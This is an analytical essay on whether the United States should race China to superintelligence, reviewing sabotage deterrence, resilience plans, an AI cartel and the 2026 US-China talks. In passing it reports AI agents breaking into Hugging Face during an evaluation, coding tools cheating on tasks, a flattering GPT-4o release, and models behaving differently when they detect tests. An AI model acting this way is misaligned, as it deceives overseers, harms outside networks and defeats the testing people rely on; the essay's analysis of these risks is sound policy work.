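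The case against racing doesn't have to settle how likely AI is to escape human control, which is a large debate. Katzke and Futerman take no position on it. Rendall and colleagues say the main worry is that developers reward AI for its behaviour but mostly can't tell the reasons behind it, so a system could behave well in training for reasons that lead it to behave badly later. They cite a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043, but they describe the likelihood of a superintelligence with the wrong goals as controversial.

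The danger relevant to a decision about racing is the danger that hurrying adds. Suppose careful development carried a 5 per cent chance of disaster and hurried development an 8 per cent chance. Racing would then add three percentage points, and the other five would come from building superintelligence at all. Someone who thinks the total danger is tiny should think the danger added by racing is tiny too.

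In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing adds danger by reducing the time and resources available for safety research. If racing doubles the speed of progress, safety researchers have half as long to study each generation of models and use it in their own work before a better one replaces it. Competition also draws people and computing power away from safety and into making systems more capable.

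Supporters of racing can reply that slowing AI down also slows safety research, because safety researchers need powerful models to study and may need them as assistants. Nobody in 2010, for example, could have done much to make today's chatbots safe. This is a good argument against stopping too early, when researchers have little to work on, but not against advancing more slowly, because researchers would get the same models and have more time with each one.

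A race also makes it harder for developers to stop building more capable systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which development is safe as long as a developer's safety methods can handle the most capable system it has built. Much of safety research consists of tests that detect when a system is about to become too capable for those methods. These tests do little good if the developer won't stop for fear of losing the race.

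Katzke and Futerman think racing is more dangerous if AI can provide a decisive advantage. To be decisive, an American system would have to leap ahead of both China's AI and its army before China could catch up or interfere. Safety methods that worked on one generation of AI might fail on a vastly more capable one, and developers would have no time to invent new methods. But if AI is capable of such a leap, careful developers will face it too, so racing adds to the danger mainly by giving developers a reason not to pause beforehand.

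Better engineering would not remove every danger either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five possible catastrophes, which they define as events at least as bad as the deaths of 100 million people. Only one of them, a takeover by AI with the wrong goals, would go away if engineers learned to make AI do what its makers want. Someone could still use an obedient system to dominate everyone else, or a frightened rival could start a war. A series of smaller shocks could wear societies down until they collapsed. People could also hand over one decision after another, each for a good reason, until they no longer ran anything important. Societies have to deal with those four through laws, treaties and habits, and faster computers do little to speed up lawmaking.

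### Corners that companies already cut

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in his chapter of the RAND collection that competition has already made companies less careful. He notes that in 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all had safety policies that said they might relax their safeguards if other companies did.

By 2025, AI companies gave outsiders between a few days and a few weeks to test new models before release, according to the companies' own documents. Two years earlier, some companies had held finished models back for many months. Brundage argues that improvement in safety work does not fully explain the shorter time, because companies that had improved would also have fixed more of the known faults before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered users too much, and users caught Anthropic's Claude Code and other programming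 tools cheating on the problems they were supposed to solve.

Brundage's evidence on security is more worrying for countries that race. Researchers at RAND found that leading companies were years away from reliable protection against the best state hackers, while the companies expected to build extremely capable systems within months or years. Brundage also cites reports that a hacker broke into OpenAI in 2023 and that a Chinese national stole trade secrets from Google. If a country leaves its best models this exposed, its rival could steal them and gain from the country's own efforts to race ahead.

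Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add the example of OpenAI, which promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control superintelligence. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024 and, according to press reports, had not kept the promise.

Most of this evidence concerns American companies competing with one another. A supporter of a national Manhattan Project could even cite it in support, because a single government laboratory would have no domestic competitors and could have much better security. That is a reasonable answer to the evidence on testing, but the laboratory would still be racing China, and its managers would be under orders to hurry.

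The most striking case since then came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, examined the agents' behaviour and reasoning in its *Brief independent investigation* (2026). Rendall and colleagues cite that report as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of a reward. The break-in is also evidence that a leading company failed to contain its own systems during a test. Neither point proves that competition was to blame, which would require evidence that OpenAI skipped precautions because it was in a hurry.

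Testing has also become harder. Rendall and colleagues write that the most advanced models can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently when they notice, citing OpenAI's 2026 safety documentation for its GPT-6 Astra model. A week of tests reveals less about such a model, so testers need more time, but competition gives companies a reason to allow them less.

### Would a big lead buy time?

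Aschenbrenner answers that a country far ahead of its rivals would have time to stop and check that its AI is safe. A large lead does provide that time, which refutes the claim that a racer could never stop for safety. But Katzke and Futerman think a large lead would provoke an attack. A rival that expects to win has no need to attack, so the danger from a frightened rival is lowest when the race is close, but then the leader has no months to spare for safety. Once the leader is far enough ahead to pause for half a year, the follower has reason to lose hope of catching up and to use force while it still can.

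Brands might answer that a weaker country won't attack once it knows it can't win. That may be true when the gap has become too wide to close, but Katzke and Futerman fear an earlier attack, while the gap is opening and a few missiles could still close it.

An intelligence explosion might open the gap too quickly for China to react. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that it would also raise the chance of losing control, because AI would be improving faster than people could check it, and that a superintelligence gives a country no advantage if the country does not control it.

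Rendall and colleagues also question two of Aschenbrenner's assumptions. He seems to assume that once America had superintelligence, it could either frighten China into accepting its safety rules or disarm China without unacceptable harm. He also assumes that America would want to use its lead to work on safety. They see little sign of that in the Trump administration, and write that its cuts to probationary staff in early 2025 meant dismissing most federal employees who worked on AI. Another president might take more care, but would still have to deal with a nuclear-armed China that did not want to accept American rules.

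### What if China races anyway?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that anyone who defends racing as in the national interest has to assume four things: AGI is feasible soon, controlling it would give a decisive advantage, the nation's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage, and some other country is already racing or likely to start. They grant all four while describing the dangers of a race, then later dispute the second and fourth.

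The best reply from advocates of racing is that someone else will race anyway. If China is going to build superintelligence whatever America does, American restraint won't prevent an accident, and Chinese developers may be less careful than American ones. Rendall and colleagues unintentionally support this reply. They cite a 2020 study that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns, and they warn that the least cautious developer may decide what happens to everyone. Advocates of racing can argue that this is why a careful country should build superintelligence first.

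But finishing first protects people only if the winner then stops the others. Otherwise the careless developer finishes a year later and the accident happens anyway. The reply therefore holds only if America has a decisive advantage and uses it, and that prospect would give China its reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example in which a rational government would build superintelligence despite the danger. The United States believes it has a 90 per cent chance of controlling the system and a 10 per cent chance of disaster. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad as that disaster, whether or not China controls the system. The United States therefore builds the system because doing so carries the smaller risk.

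The example leaves out war. If the American project carried a separate 15 per cent chance of a ruinous war, the total danger would be more than 23 per cent, and holding back would be safer. Holding back would also be safer if it reduced China's interest in racing enough to lower the chance of a Chinese system from 20 per cent to 5 per cent.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think American restraint would make China somewhat less likely to race, because an American race persuades China that it has to race to protect itself. They don't say what a country should do if it were certain that its rival would race regardless. They consider that certainty unrealistic, since no country is bound to race and its rivals can influence its choice. Their argument therefore doesn't answer supporters of racing who object to America stopping alone while China carries on. To reject a proposal that both countries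 slow down together, those supporters also have to show that China would refuse or cheat.

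## The case that both risks can be reduced together

Katzke and Futerman treat China's motive to attack an American superintelligence project as a reason not to start one. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang base a policy on the same motive. Wang had told Trump six weeks earlier that America must win the AI war, but the paper proposes that each country should expect the other to sabotage any attempt to win outright. If sabotage keeps either country from winning, the other doesn't have to lose, and there is little to gain by hurrying.

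Several researchers at RAND also think the United States can avoid both defeat and instability, but they would rather make attacks pointless than threaten to carry them out. Two political scientists, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, want governments and companies to make military AI easier to recognise. No government has adopted any of these plans, though the dialogue that Washington and Beijing opened in 2026 touches on a few of the same ideas.

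### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call their idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. It works like this:

1. Each government watches the other's most advanced AI projects.
2. If a project seems about to give its owner unbeatable power, or to escape its owner's control, the rival government sabotages it.
3. The sabotage can be as discreet as hacking that spoils the training of a model, or as open as destroying a data centre.
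4. Each government expects this, so neither makes a bid for dominance.

MAIM would stop an American bid for AI dominance as well as a Chinese one, so the United States would have to give up the decisive lead that Aschenbrenner wants, but it would never have to face a decisive Chinese lead. MAIM might also prevent some accidents, since a government could sabotage a project that it considered reckless.

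The plan assumes that each side can see the danger in time, reach the other's project and damage it without starting a larger war. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND doubt all three, and Mazarr repeats their criticisms in a later essay (Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*). They argue that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. They also argue that spies could not report on a rival's progress reliably enough to justify a war, and that there is no obvious threshold at which progress becomes intolerable. A country that finished its superintelligence early could also use it to block an attack, so the threat of sabotage might encourage both sides to hurry.

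An unclear threshold can lead a government to attack on false alarms. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance in any year that a rival is on the verge of unbeatable AI. A spy agency would detect this nine times out of ten, but would also raise a false alarm in one in ten of the other years. Only about a third of its alarms would be genuine. A government that acted on every alarm would usually be attacking a project that posed no immediate threat, and the victim would have good reason to retaliate. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr fear that the result would be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

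A writer for the Lowy Institute thinks deterrence fails for a different reason. Both sides lose a nuclear war, but the winner of a race to AGI might gain everything, while the risk of extinction falls on everyone. Each government might therefore launch a system it knew to be unsafe to keep the other from going first. MAIM overcomes this objection only if saboteurs can reliably stop a project before it finishes, because then neither government could expect to win the race.

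Supporters of MAIM can reply that sabotage needn't destroy hundreds of targets, because delaying a rival may be enough. Around 2010, the Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked roughly a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges without starting a war. Vague thresholds can also deter. NATO never told the Soviet Union exactly how far Soviet tanks could advance before it would use nuclear weapons, so Soviet leaders had to allow for an early nuclear response.

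Both precedents are weaker than they look. Iran replaced its centrifuges, and it had no nuclear weapons to threaten the saboteurs with. Everyone would have noticed Soviet tanks crossing into West Germany, but a laboratory can make a breakthrough without outsiders knowing. A frightened government could plausibly try to hack a rival's AI project, but it is much less plausible that two governments could rely on such hacking, year after year, to keep the peace.

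### Restraint, reassurance and resilience

Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. The superpowers kept the peace because striking first was pointless, but MAIM would make striking first the normal response to danger. His alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, has four parts.

The United States and China would first make formal promises not to attack each other's AI projects. Washington would support its promise by being open about its military posture and not using new AI capabilities to subjugate other countries. The two governments could also work together against dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to design a pathogen.

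Mazarr doesn't expect the two governments to trust these promises very far, so the United States would also need excellent intelligence about AI in China and elsewhere to learn which capabilities were advancing fastest and who was responsible when something went wrong. It would keep investing in AI so that it never fell decisively behind.

Most of all, the United States would make itself less vulnerable to attack. Companies and the government would disperse, hide and defend data centres, and build spare capacity. Operators of power grids and other vital services would improve their security and practise working with damaged systems. China would have less reason to attack American AI if an attack would achieve little.

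All this assumes that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so that there is no single day on which China has to attack or submit. Mazarr expects many small steps, with AI far ahead of people in some fields and much less useful in others, such as biology, where causes interact in complicated ways. Even good ideas would take years to put into practice. An AI system might design a new missile in an afternoon, but a factory would still have to build it and an army would have to test it.

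Mazarr therefore worries less about a sudden shift of power than about a series of smaller emergencies, in which criminals misuse AI or a system causes harm without being told to. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was arguably one such emergency. Neither government can prevent them by threatening the other's data centres.

As evidence that leaders share his view, Mazarr notes that most reports on Chinese official thinking describe a gradual competition, in which applying AI widely matters as much as having the best model. American officials assume that they are ahead and can stay there. This is useful evidence of how leaders feel now, but it is of little help in predicting how they would feel in a crisis, and Mazarr admits that a single, dramatic threshold could change everything.

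If AI improves itself as fast as Aschenbrenner thinks it might, a promise not to attack will mean very little, because each government will fear that its rival is months from an unbeatable advantage. Mazarr replies that resilience would still absorb some of the shock. That is true of a preventive attack, since scattered data centres would be harder to destroy with missiles or hacking, whatever anyone had promised. Resilience is less reassuring if the country that has pulled ahead really does have a superintelligence.

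Parts of the plan also work against each other. Hiding data centres protects them, but it makes American progress harder for China to judge and reassurance less convincing. Submarines suggest a partial solution. Satellites could count them in harbour and at shipyards, so each superpower knew roughly how many the other had without knowing where they were at sea. Governments might similarly reveal how much computing power they own without revealing where all of it is. Steady investment is harder to reconcile with reassurance, because a country that spends heavily to avoid falling behind looks much like one trying to win.

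### Being able to ride it out

Karl Mueller has since developed a plan that requires less from China. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), written with his RAND colleague David Frelinger, draws on the developments that made the nuclear rivalry more stable. To "ride out" a nuclear attack means to absorb it and still be able to respond. A government whose missiles can survive an attack doesn't have to fire them at the first warning, so it can wait to find out whether an alarm like Petrov's is false.

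The equivalent for AI would be for the United States to make its data centres, chip supplies and the rest of its AI industry resilient enough that an attack could not halt its progress. It would also develop ways to counter China's AI-enabled weapons as they evolved. If Chinese AI became good at finding submarines, for example, the US Navy might need better decoys. These measures would leave China with less to gain from an attack, whether it was behind and wanted to catch up or ahead and wanted to exploit its lead.

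Frelinger and Mueller think the United States should prioritize avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes, and keep as many options open as possible. Their plan is not meant to win the race or slow it down. It can begin without a treaty and doesn't depend on predicting when AGI will arrive.

Rideout assumes, however, that defences can keep up. Nobody can prepare a specific defence against a weapon that nobody has imagined, and if AI packed a century of military research into a decade, a defender several years behind might never catch up. The United States would probably need AI almost as good as China's to develop counters in time, so it would still have to stay near the front of the race, even if it didn't need to win.

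Surviving is easier than winning, because an attacker who wants to disarm a nuclear power must find and destroy nearly all its weapons, while the defender needs only enough to retaliate. In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that decoys, computers cut off from outside networks and other simple defences would make the attacker's task too uncertain even for a country with AGI. If he is right, Rideout can work even if China has a fairly large lead, but otherwise no affordable amount of resilience is likely to be enough.

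Being able to withstand an attack wouldn't make AI developers more careful. American companies could still cut corners in a hurry, and a system that escaped their control would already be inside the country's defences. American resilience also does nothing to calm China, which would still have to worry about what the United States might do with a lead. China would be safer, and probably calmer, if it built the same defences, but the United States can't build them for it.

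### A cartel for military AI

Vaynman and Volpe, in the same collection, suggest that governments could instead make their military AI easier to recognise. They argue that ordinary arms control would fail because inspectors need to tell weapons from civilian technology without learning too many secrets. Nuclear inspectors have a fairly easy job because bomb programmes need conspicuous facilities that most of the economy never uses.

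Limits on AI are much harder to verify, because the same chips and models may serve both a bank and an air force. To learn what a data centre was doing, inspectors might have to examine every customer's code and data, which would expose military plans and commercial secrets. If they looked less closely, they would miss cheating. Vaynman and Volpe call this an arms control "dead zone".

Their proposal is to make military AI look different instead of trying to limit AI itself. They would leave this to a small group of leading countries and companies, which they call an AI cartel, because a treaty that every country had to accept would be harder to agree. It would work as follows:

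1. The members agree on standards that set military AI apart, such as watermarks that outsiders can check, separate hardware or particular safety procedures.
2. Companies build to those standards, because governments pay more for approved products and help with the cost of complying.
3. Companies that refuse lose access to valuable markets.
4. Each government can then see more of what its rival's armed forces are doing, without searching the rest of its rival's economy.

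Suppose both armed forces agreed to run their models only on specially marked chips. Inspectors could check that a cloud company's data centre had none of these chips without reading any customer's files. American officials would have less reason to treat every large Chinese data centre as a weapon.

The plan depends on governments being willing to show which systems are military. China's policy of civil-military fusion, which encourages civilian companies and the armed forces to share technology, suggests that China may be unwilling. A government could also try to hide a military model by running it on ordinary chips. The editors of the collection acknowledge that the proposal replaces a technical problem with a political one, but they consider that an improvement.

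Supporters could answer that cheats would lose customers, and that companies would have a financial reason to report one another. These incentives might work for everyday military products, such as software that guides drones. But losing some export sales would hardly matter to a government that expected to gain a decisive advantage.

The bigger gap is that the first superintelligence may well come from a commercial laboratory and have no military purpose until someone gives it one. Until then, a watermark on military AI would reveal nothing about it. Vaynman and Volpe's cartel could therefore make an ordinary arms race less frightening, but would do little to stop a sudden bid for dominance.

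### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

The US-China dialogue is the best available test of whether the two countries will cooperate on any of this. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to begin it, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Former American officials told Chow that the talks could give Washington a better view of China's advances and weaknesses, something Mazarr wants.

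The first round of US-China talks on AI took place in September as part of trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, led the talks, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from the Taiwanese news site UDN. That month the two governments agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents and to keep talking.

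If an American company's agents escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese network, Beijing might think the attack was deliberate. A quick call from Washington over the channel could prevent a dangerous response, if Beijing believed the explanation. But by mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

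Trump and Xi went a little further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out that no written statement from the talks includes this promise. (The Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence", or SI.) Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* says the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions keeping AI under human control but no limits on military systems.

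It is also unclear what the promise requires. It might allow a commander to approve a whole campaign and let AI choose every target, or it might require a commander to confirm each strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi agreed that people must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers many more operations but is vaguer. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever AI recommends.

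On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in September he had been reluctant to add any, for fear of losing America's lead. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

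Neither country has stopped competing. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent insisted afterwards that American laboratories had to keep their lead (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). On 1 December China's commerce ministry accused Washington of trying to suppress Chinese AI and said such measures went against what the two presidents had agreed (UDN, *美政府示警大陸投資風險*).

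UDN gave 27 November as the date of the next round, but neither government seems to have published the results by early December. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri suggests that the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would address loss of control more directly than anything they have announced so far. The dialogue does not yet oblige either country to slow down, although ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* suggests that the United States could regulate alone and keep its lead.

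### Which risk each proposal lowers more

MAIM lowers the risk of losing the race more than it lowers the risk of instability. If it worked, neither country would have to submit to the other's superintelligence. But both would live under a permanent threat of sabotage, and a false alarm might start the war the plan is meant to prevent.

Mazarr's plan reduces the risk of instability more than the risk of losing. Promises, better intelligence and protected data centres would all make a preventive attack less tempting. To guard against losing, he relies mostly on continued American investment, which would probably happen anyway.

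Rideout is harder to classify, because it would both discourage a Chinese attack and make a Chinese lead less harmful. It probably does more to limit the harm of losing the race than to reduce instability. A country that can withstand its rival's best weapons can come second and still be secure, at least militarily. But Rideout would leave China's own fears and the danger of losing control of AI largely unchanged.

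The AI cartel mainly lowers the risk of instability, because governments that can recognise each other's military systems have less reason to assume the worst. The dialogue has also lowered this risk so far, but only slightly. An incident channel might stop an accident from becoming a war if someone answers it.

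## Would a lead in AI be decisive?

Both MAIM and the argument for taking grave risks to win the AI race make sense only if AI could give a country unbeatable power. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a couple of years would be enough to defeat even a nuclear-armed rival. James Fearon disagrees in "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", his chapter in the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues. He uses "AGI" to cover everything from today's models to superintelligence, so that his argument holds however intelligent AI becomes.

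Fearon starts from the economist Thomas Schelling's idea that a country with nuclear weapons can destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its enemy's army. Size therefore matters much less than it used to. North Korea has 7 per cent of America's population, a tiny economy and far fewer warheads, but Fearon thinks its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. American superiority hasn't persuaded it to give them up. If he is right, a country that used AI to grow rich and build better tanks still couldn't safely conquer a nuclear-armed rival unless it could destroy the rival's nuclear weapons before launch or block nearly all of them afterwards.

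### Destroying every weapon at once

An attacker trying to disarm a well-prepared nuclear power has to find and destroy submarines at sea, launchers on trucks, bombers that may be hidden or already in the air, and buried stores of warheads. It has to do this almost all at once, because any weapons that survive can be used to retaliate. Missiles in silos are easy to find, but a government can keep them ready to launch within minutes of a warning.

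Small chances of failure add up quickly. If an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 200 targets, and the chances are independent, it has only a 13 per cent chance of destroying them all. At 99.9 per cent per target, there is still almost a one in five chance that at least one survives, and a single submarine may carry dozens of warheads.

The attacker can't rehearse a disarming strike, either, because it happens once, against an enemy who is trying to hide. Engineers can make an air traffic system very reliable because it runs every day and they can learn from its small failures. The attacker can test a sensor or a missile separately and simulate the rest, but the simulation will rely on its designers' guesses about where the submarines are and how the other side will react. Fearon can't see how even AGI could reliably estimate the odds of an operation with thousands of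 uncertain steps. A president might therefore not know whether even a brilliant plan had a 60 or a 99 per cent chance of working. Edward Geist of RAND, whom Fearon cites, makes the stronger claim that no computer could combine the data from all the necessary sensors well enough, because the problem is too complex and too much information is missing.

If a single hack of a command network could block every missile launch, the attacker wouldn't need 200 separate successes. Fearon replies that nuclear forces already keep many of their computers off outside networks and could do so much more strictly. They could also protect radio orders with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. And a network failure is usually temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before engineers restored the connection.

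The defender has many other options, and most of them don't require advanced AI. It can build decoys, or hide weapons on the seabed, in distant orbits or even inside the rival's territory. If AI made submarines easy to detect at sea, the defender could move its missile submarines into large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy submarine hunters can't follow. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances by itself, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

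Some of these remedies are alarming. A bomb hidden near a rival's port could fall into the wrong hands, and its discovery could start a war. Fearon accepts that restoring deterrence might be costly and dangerous. His conclusion applies only to countries whose forces are well prepared, and a country that had just learned its submarines could be detected couldn't move them to a lake within days. The case that a lead would be decisive is strongest in the period before a country can adapt, and an intelligence explosion would make that period more dangerous by giving the defender less warning.

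But the United States has much less to fear from such a surprise than China does. It has several times as many warheads, and its 14 missile submarines are much quieter than China's. China would need a far greater advantage to disarm the United States than vice versa. Fearon's argument is therefore strongest on whether coming second would leave the United States defenceless, which is the question that matters most to an American who dreads losing.

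### Blocking the missiles

Ronald Reagan proposed a shield against Soviet missiles in 1983, and Donald Trump has revived the idea as the "Golden Dome". Fearon thinks a near-perfect shield would be even harder to build than a disarming strike, because an opponent can study the shield and design weapons to get past it. Hypersonic missiles and weapons that travel partway around the Earth in orbit can change course in flight, and if a random device picks the turns, no computer can predict them. Cheap decoys give the defence many more objects to track. If the defender learned to hijack the signals that guide missiles, the attacker could program the missiles before launch and send no signals.

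A shield also has to be almost perfect to be of much use for coercion. If China launched 300 warheads and the shield stopped 99 per cent of them, three would still reach American cities.

Even a perfect shield would stop only weapons that arrive by air. Fearon points out that smugglers bring huge quantities of drugs into countries that try hard to keep them out, and that a small nuclear device could be smuggled the same way. Underwater drones could carry other devices into harbours. In 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and used them to attack airfields, which shows that a determined country can get weapons past a heavily defended border.

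### Weapons that nobody can imagine

A superintelligence might find a method that isn't on Fearon's list. In 1900, a careful strategist could have given good reasons why no single bomb would ever destroy a city, and he would have been wrong because he didn't know about nuclear fission. Someone who lists the limits of a superintelligence today could be making the same mistake.

Fearon compares this kind of argument to Calvinball, a game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go, and he works through several examples. If AGI can hack the systems that control nuclear weapons, the defender can disconnect them. Fearon has no answer if AGI can brainwash or blackmail the officers who work on the disconnected systems, but he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among our five biggest problems. If AGI can build a perfect missile shield, the other side can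 smuggle its bombs in. He writes that it "would really be something" if AGI could also detect every smuggled bomb.

The possibility that advanced AI will produce weapons we cannot yet imagine is a better argument for stopping everyone than for racing. If we had to prepare for any power that physics allows, no defence would be good enough, and the only rational policy would be to destroy advanced AI research everywhere, immediately, by force if necessary. Racing for such powers would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with them.

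Fearon also thinks we can identify some limits on superintelligence. It couldn't break the laws of physics, or learn the result of a coin toss a general made in private. Complicated events would remain hard to predict, since tiny differences can change the outcome and nobody can measure them all. People would still have to put a superintelligence's ideas into practice, as Mazarr also argues, and that takes thousands of decisions by organisations whose members want different things.

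None of these limits rules out a new way to find submarines, however. Fearon has a good answer to people who are sure that superintelligence would be decisive, but someone could accept his whole argument and still see a 5 per cent chance that it would be. That is a large risk when the harm is permanent subjugation, but it doesn't justify a policy that carries a much higher chance of nuclear war.

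Fearon is more worried about what AGI could do for terrorists and other small groups. It might help them make biological or chemical weapons, and perhaps radiological ones. He notes that if anyone could design and release a deadly, infectious pathogen, more than one of the world's 8 billion people would try. He also expects better propaganda to leave people more divided and less willing to trust anyone, which would make it harder for governments to deal with other dangers. Beating China would do little to prevent either threat. Like Mazarr, Fearon thinks Washington and Beijing might work together against terrorists seeking such weapons, though he expects biology to be much harder to police than nuclear weapons.

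### Why going first wins fewer wars than expected

Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, reaches a similar conclusion about war in general. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), he writes that a military AGI could make better decisions than human commanders and make them faster, but he thinks people overestimate both advantages.

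Good decisions help less against an opponent who avoids being predictable. In rock-paper-scissors, even the cleverest player will win only a third of the rounds against someone who chooses at random. Weisiger thinks war is partly like this. Germany took a large risk when it conquered France in 1940. If the French and British had recognised the main attack through the Ardennes sooner, they might have cut off and encircled the German army. An AGI might have identified the attack as Germany's best option, but it would still have been a gamble. Early military AGI might also have blind spots, as current AI does, and an enemy would look for them.

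Speed would help more, particularly in controlling drones or tracking everything that moves on a battlefield. But any weapon that gives one side a large advantage becomes the other side's main target. In Ukraine, both armies have countered drones with jamming equipment and ordinary netting. An army that relied on AI-controlled machines would lose many and have to keep replacing them, so its advantage would depend partly on its factories.

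Weisiger expects the gap between modern armed forces and outdated ones to grow, but he expects much smaller gains against an advanced military that doesn't have AGI, partly because such a military could get many of the benefits of speed from simpler AI. Iraq's failure to adapt in time in the Gulf War, which Aschenbrenner could cite, is a poor guide to how China or the United States would perform, since both already use AI and can develop countermeasures.

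This reply is less convincing if AI greatly speeds up weapons design. Ukraine and Russia adapt at roughly the same pace, but a country that developed ten new weapons while its enemy was still countering the first could stay ahead. It would still have to build them in large numbers, and the enemy wouldn't need to match each one if it could destroy the factories or threaten nuclear retaliation.

### Four years with the only atomic bomb

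The United States once had a monopoly on the most powerful weapon in the world, the atomic bomb. That lead lasted just over four years, from the first American test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949.

The atomic bomb helped end the war with Japan, although historians dispute how much. The American monopoly on it may also have deterred a Soviet attack on western Europe while the United States cut its armed forces from about 12 million people to about 1.5 million. Nobody knows whether Stalin would have attacked otherwise.

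The American nuclear monopoly helped much less in everyday disputes. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected an American plan to put atomic energy under international control. Soviet-backed communists consolidated their power in eastern Europe and took over Czechoslovakia in February 1948. That June, Stalin blockaded West Berlin, which lay deep inside the Soviet occupation zone. The United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but the blockade lasted almost eleven months, while American and British aircraft supplied the city. Soviet forces never shot the aircraft down, perhaps partly because they feared the bomb.

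The American arsenal was also smaller than its reputation suggested, with about nine bombs in 1946 and about 50 in 1948. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon concluded that the planned bombing of 70 Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but wouldn't by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or keep its army from advancing into western Europe. For most of the monopoly, then, the United States could have done terrible damage to its rival but probably couldn't have conquered it without more sacrifice than Americans would accept.

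The United States also misjudged how long its lead would last. In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb by mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949. Soviet scientists were capable, and Stalin had given them enormous resources after Hiroshima, but spies also helped. The first Soviet bomb was a close copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki.

An advocate of racing could answer that Washington chose not to exploit its monopoly. Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of nuclear weapons, but Harry Truman never did. A more ruthless president might have got more out of the monopoly, especially in 1949, when the arsenal was growing quickly. Superintelligence could also be far more useful than 50 bombs carried by slow aircraft. So the monopoly doesn't prove that no lead can be decisive, but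 it does show that being the only country with a revolutionary weapon isn't enough. The country also needs plenty of weapons, a way to deliver them and a willingness to use them, all before its rival catches up.

Being first can matter much more in a total war. In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen points out that the Second World War would surely have turned out differently if Nazi Germany or Japan had built the bomb first. He thinks it mattered less who came second, third or fourth during the Cold War. The United States and China are hostile but not at war.

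Weisiger doubts that even a new nuclear monopoly would settle ordinary disputes, because nuclear powers have often struggled against enemies with no nuclear weapons. The United States, for instance, lost in Vietnam. It also overthrew the governments of Afghanistan and Iraq but couldn't impose the political order it wanted, and Weisiger doesn't think a lack of military power was the reason.

### How long would a lead last?

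The United States kept its nuclear monopoly for four years. Several economists and strategists expect a lead in AI to be shorter or limited to part of the field.

In a *Foreign Affairs* article of January 2026, reposted by QOSHE as *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), Colin Kahl predicted "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which each country leads in different areas. American companies had the best models, but he thought the difference was already marginal for everyday work such as translation or routine programming. Their lead in AI computing power was much larger. They controlled roughly 70 per cent of the world's total, and Chinese companies about 10 per cent. China, meanwhile, could gain ground in exports and factories. Kahl warned that Trump's decision in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers made such a split more likely.

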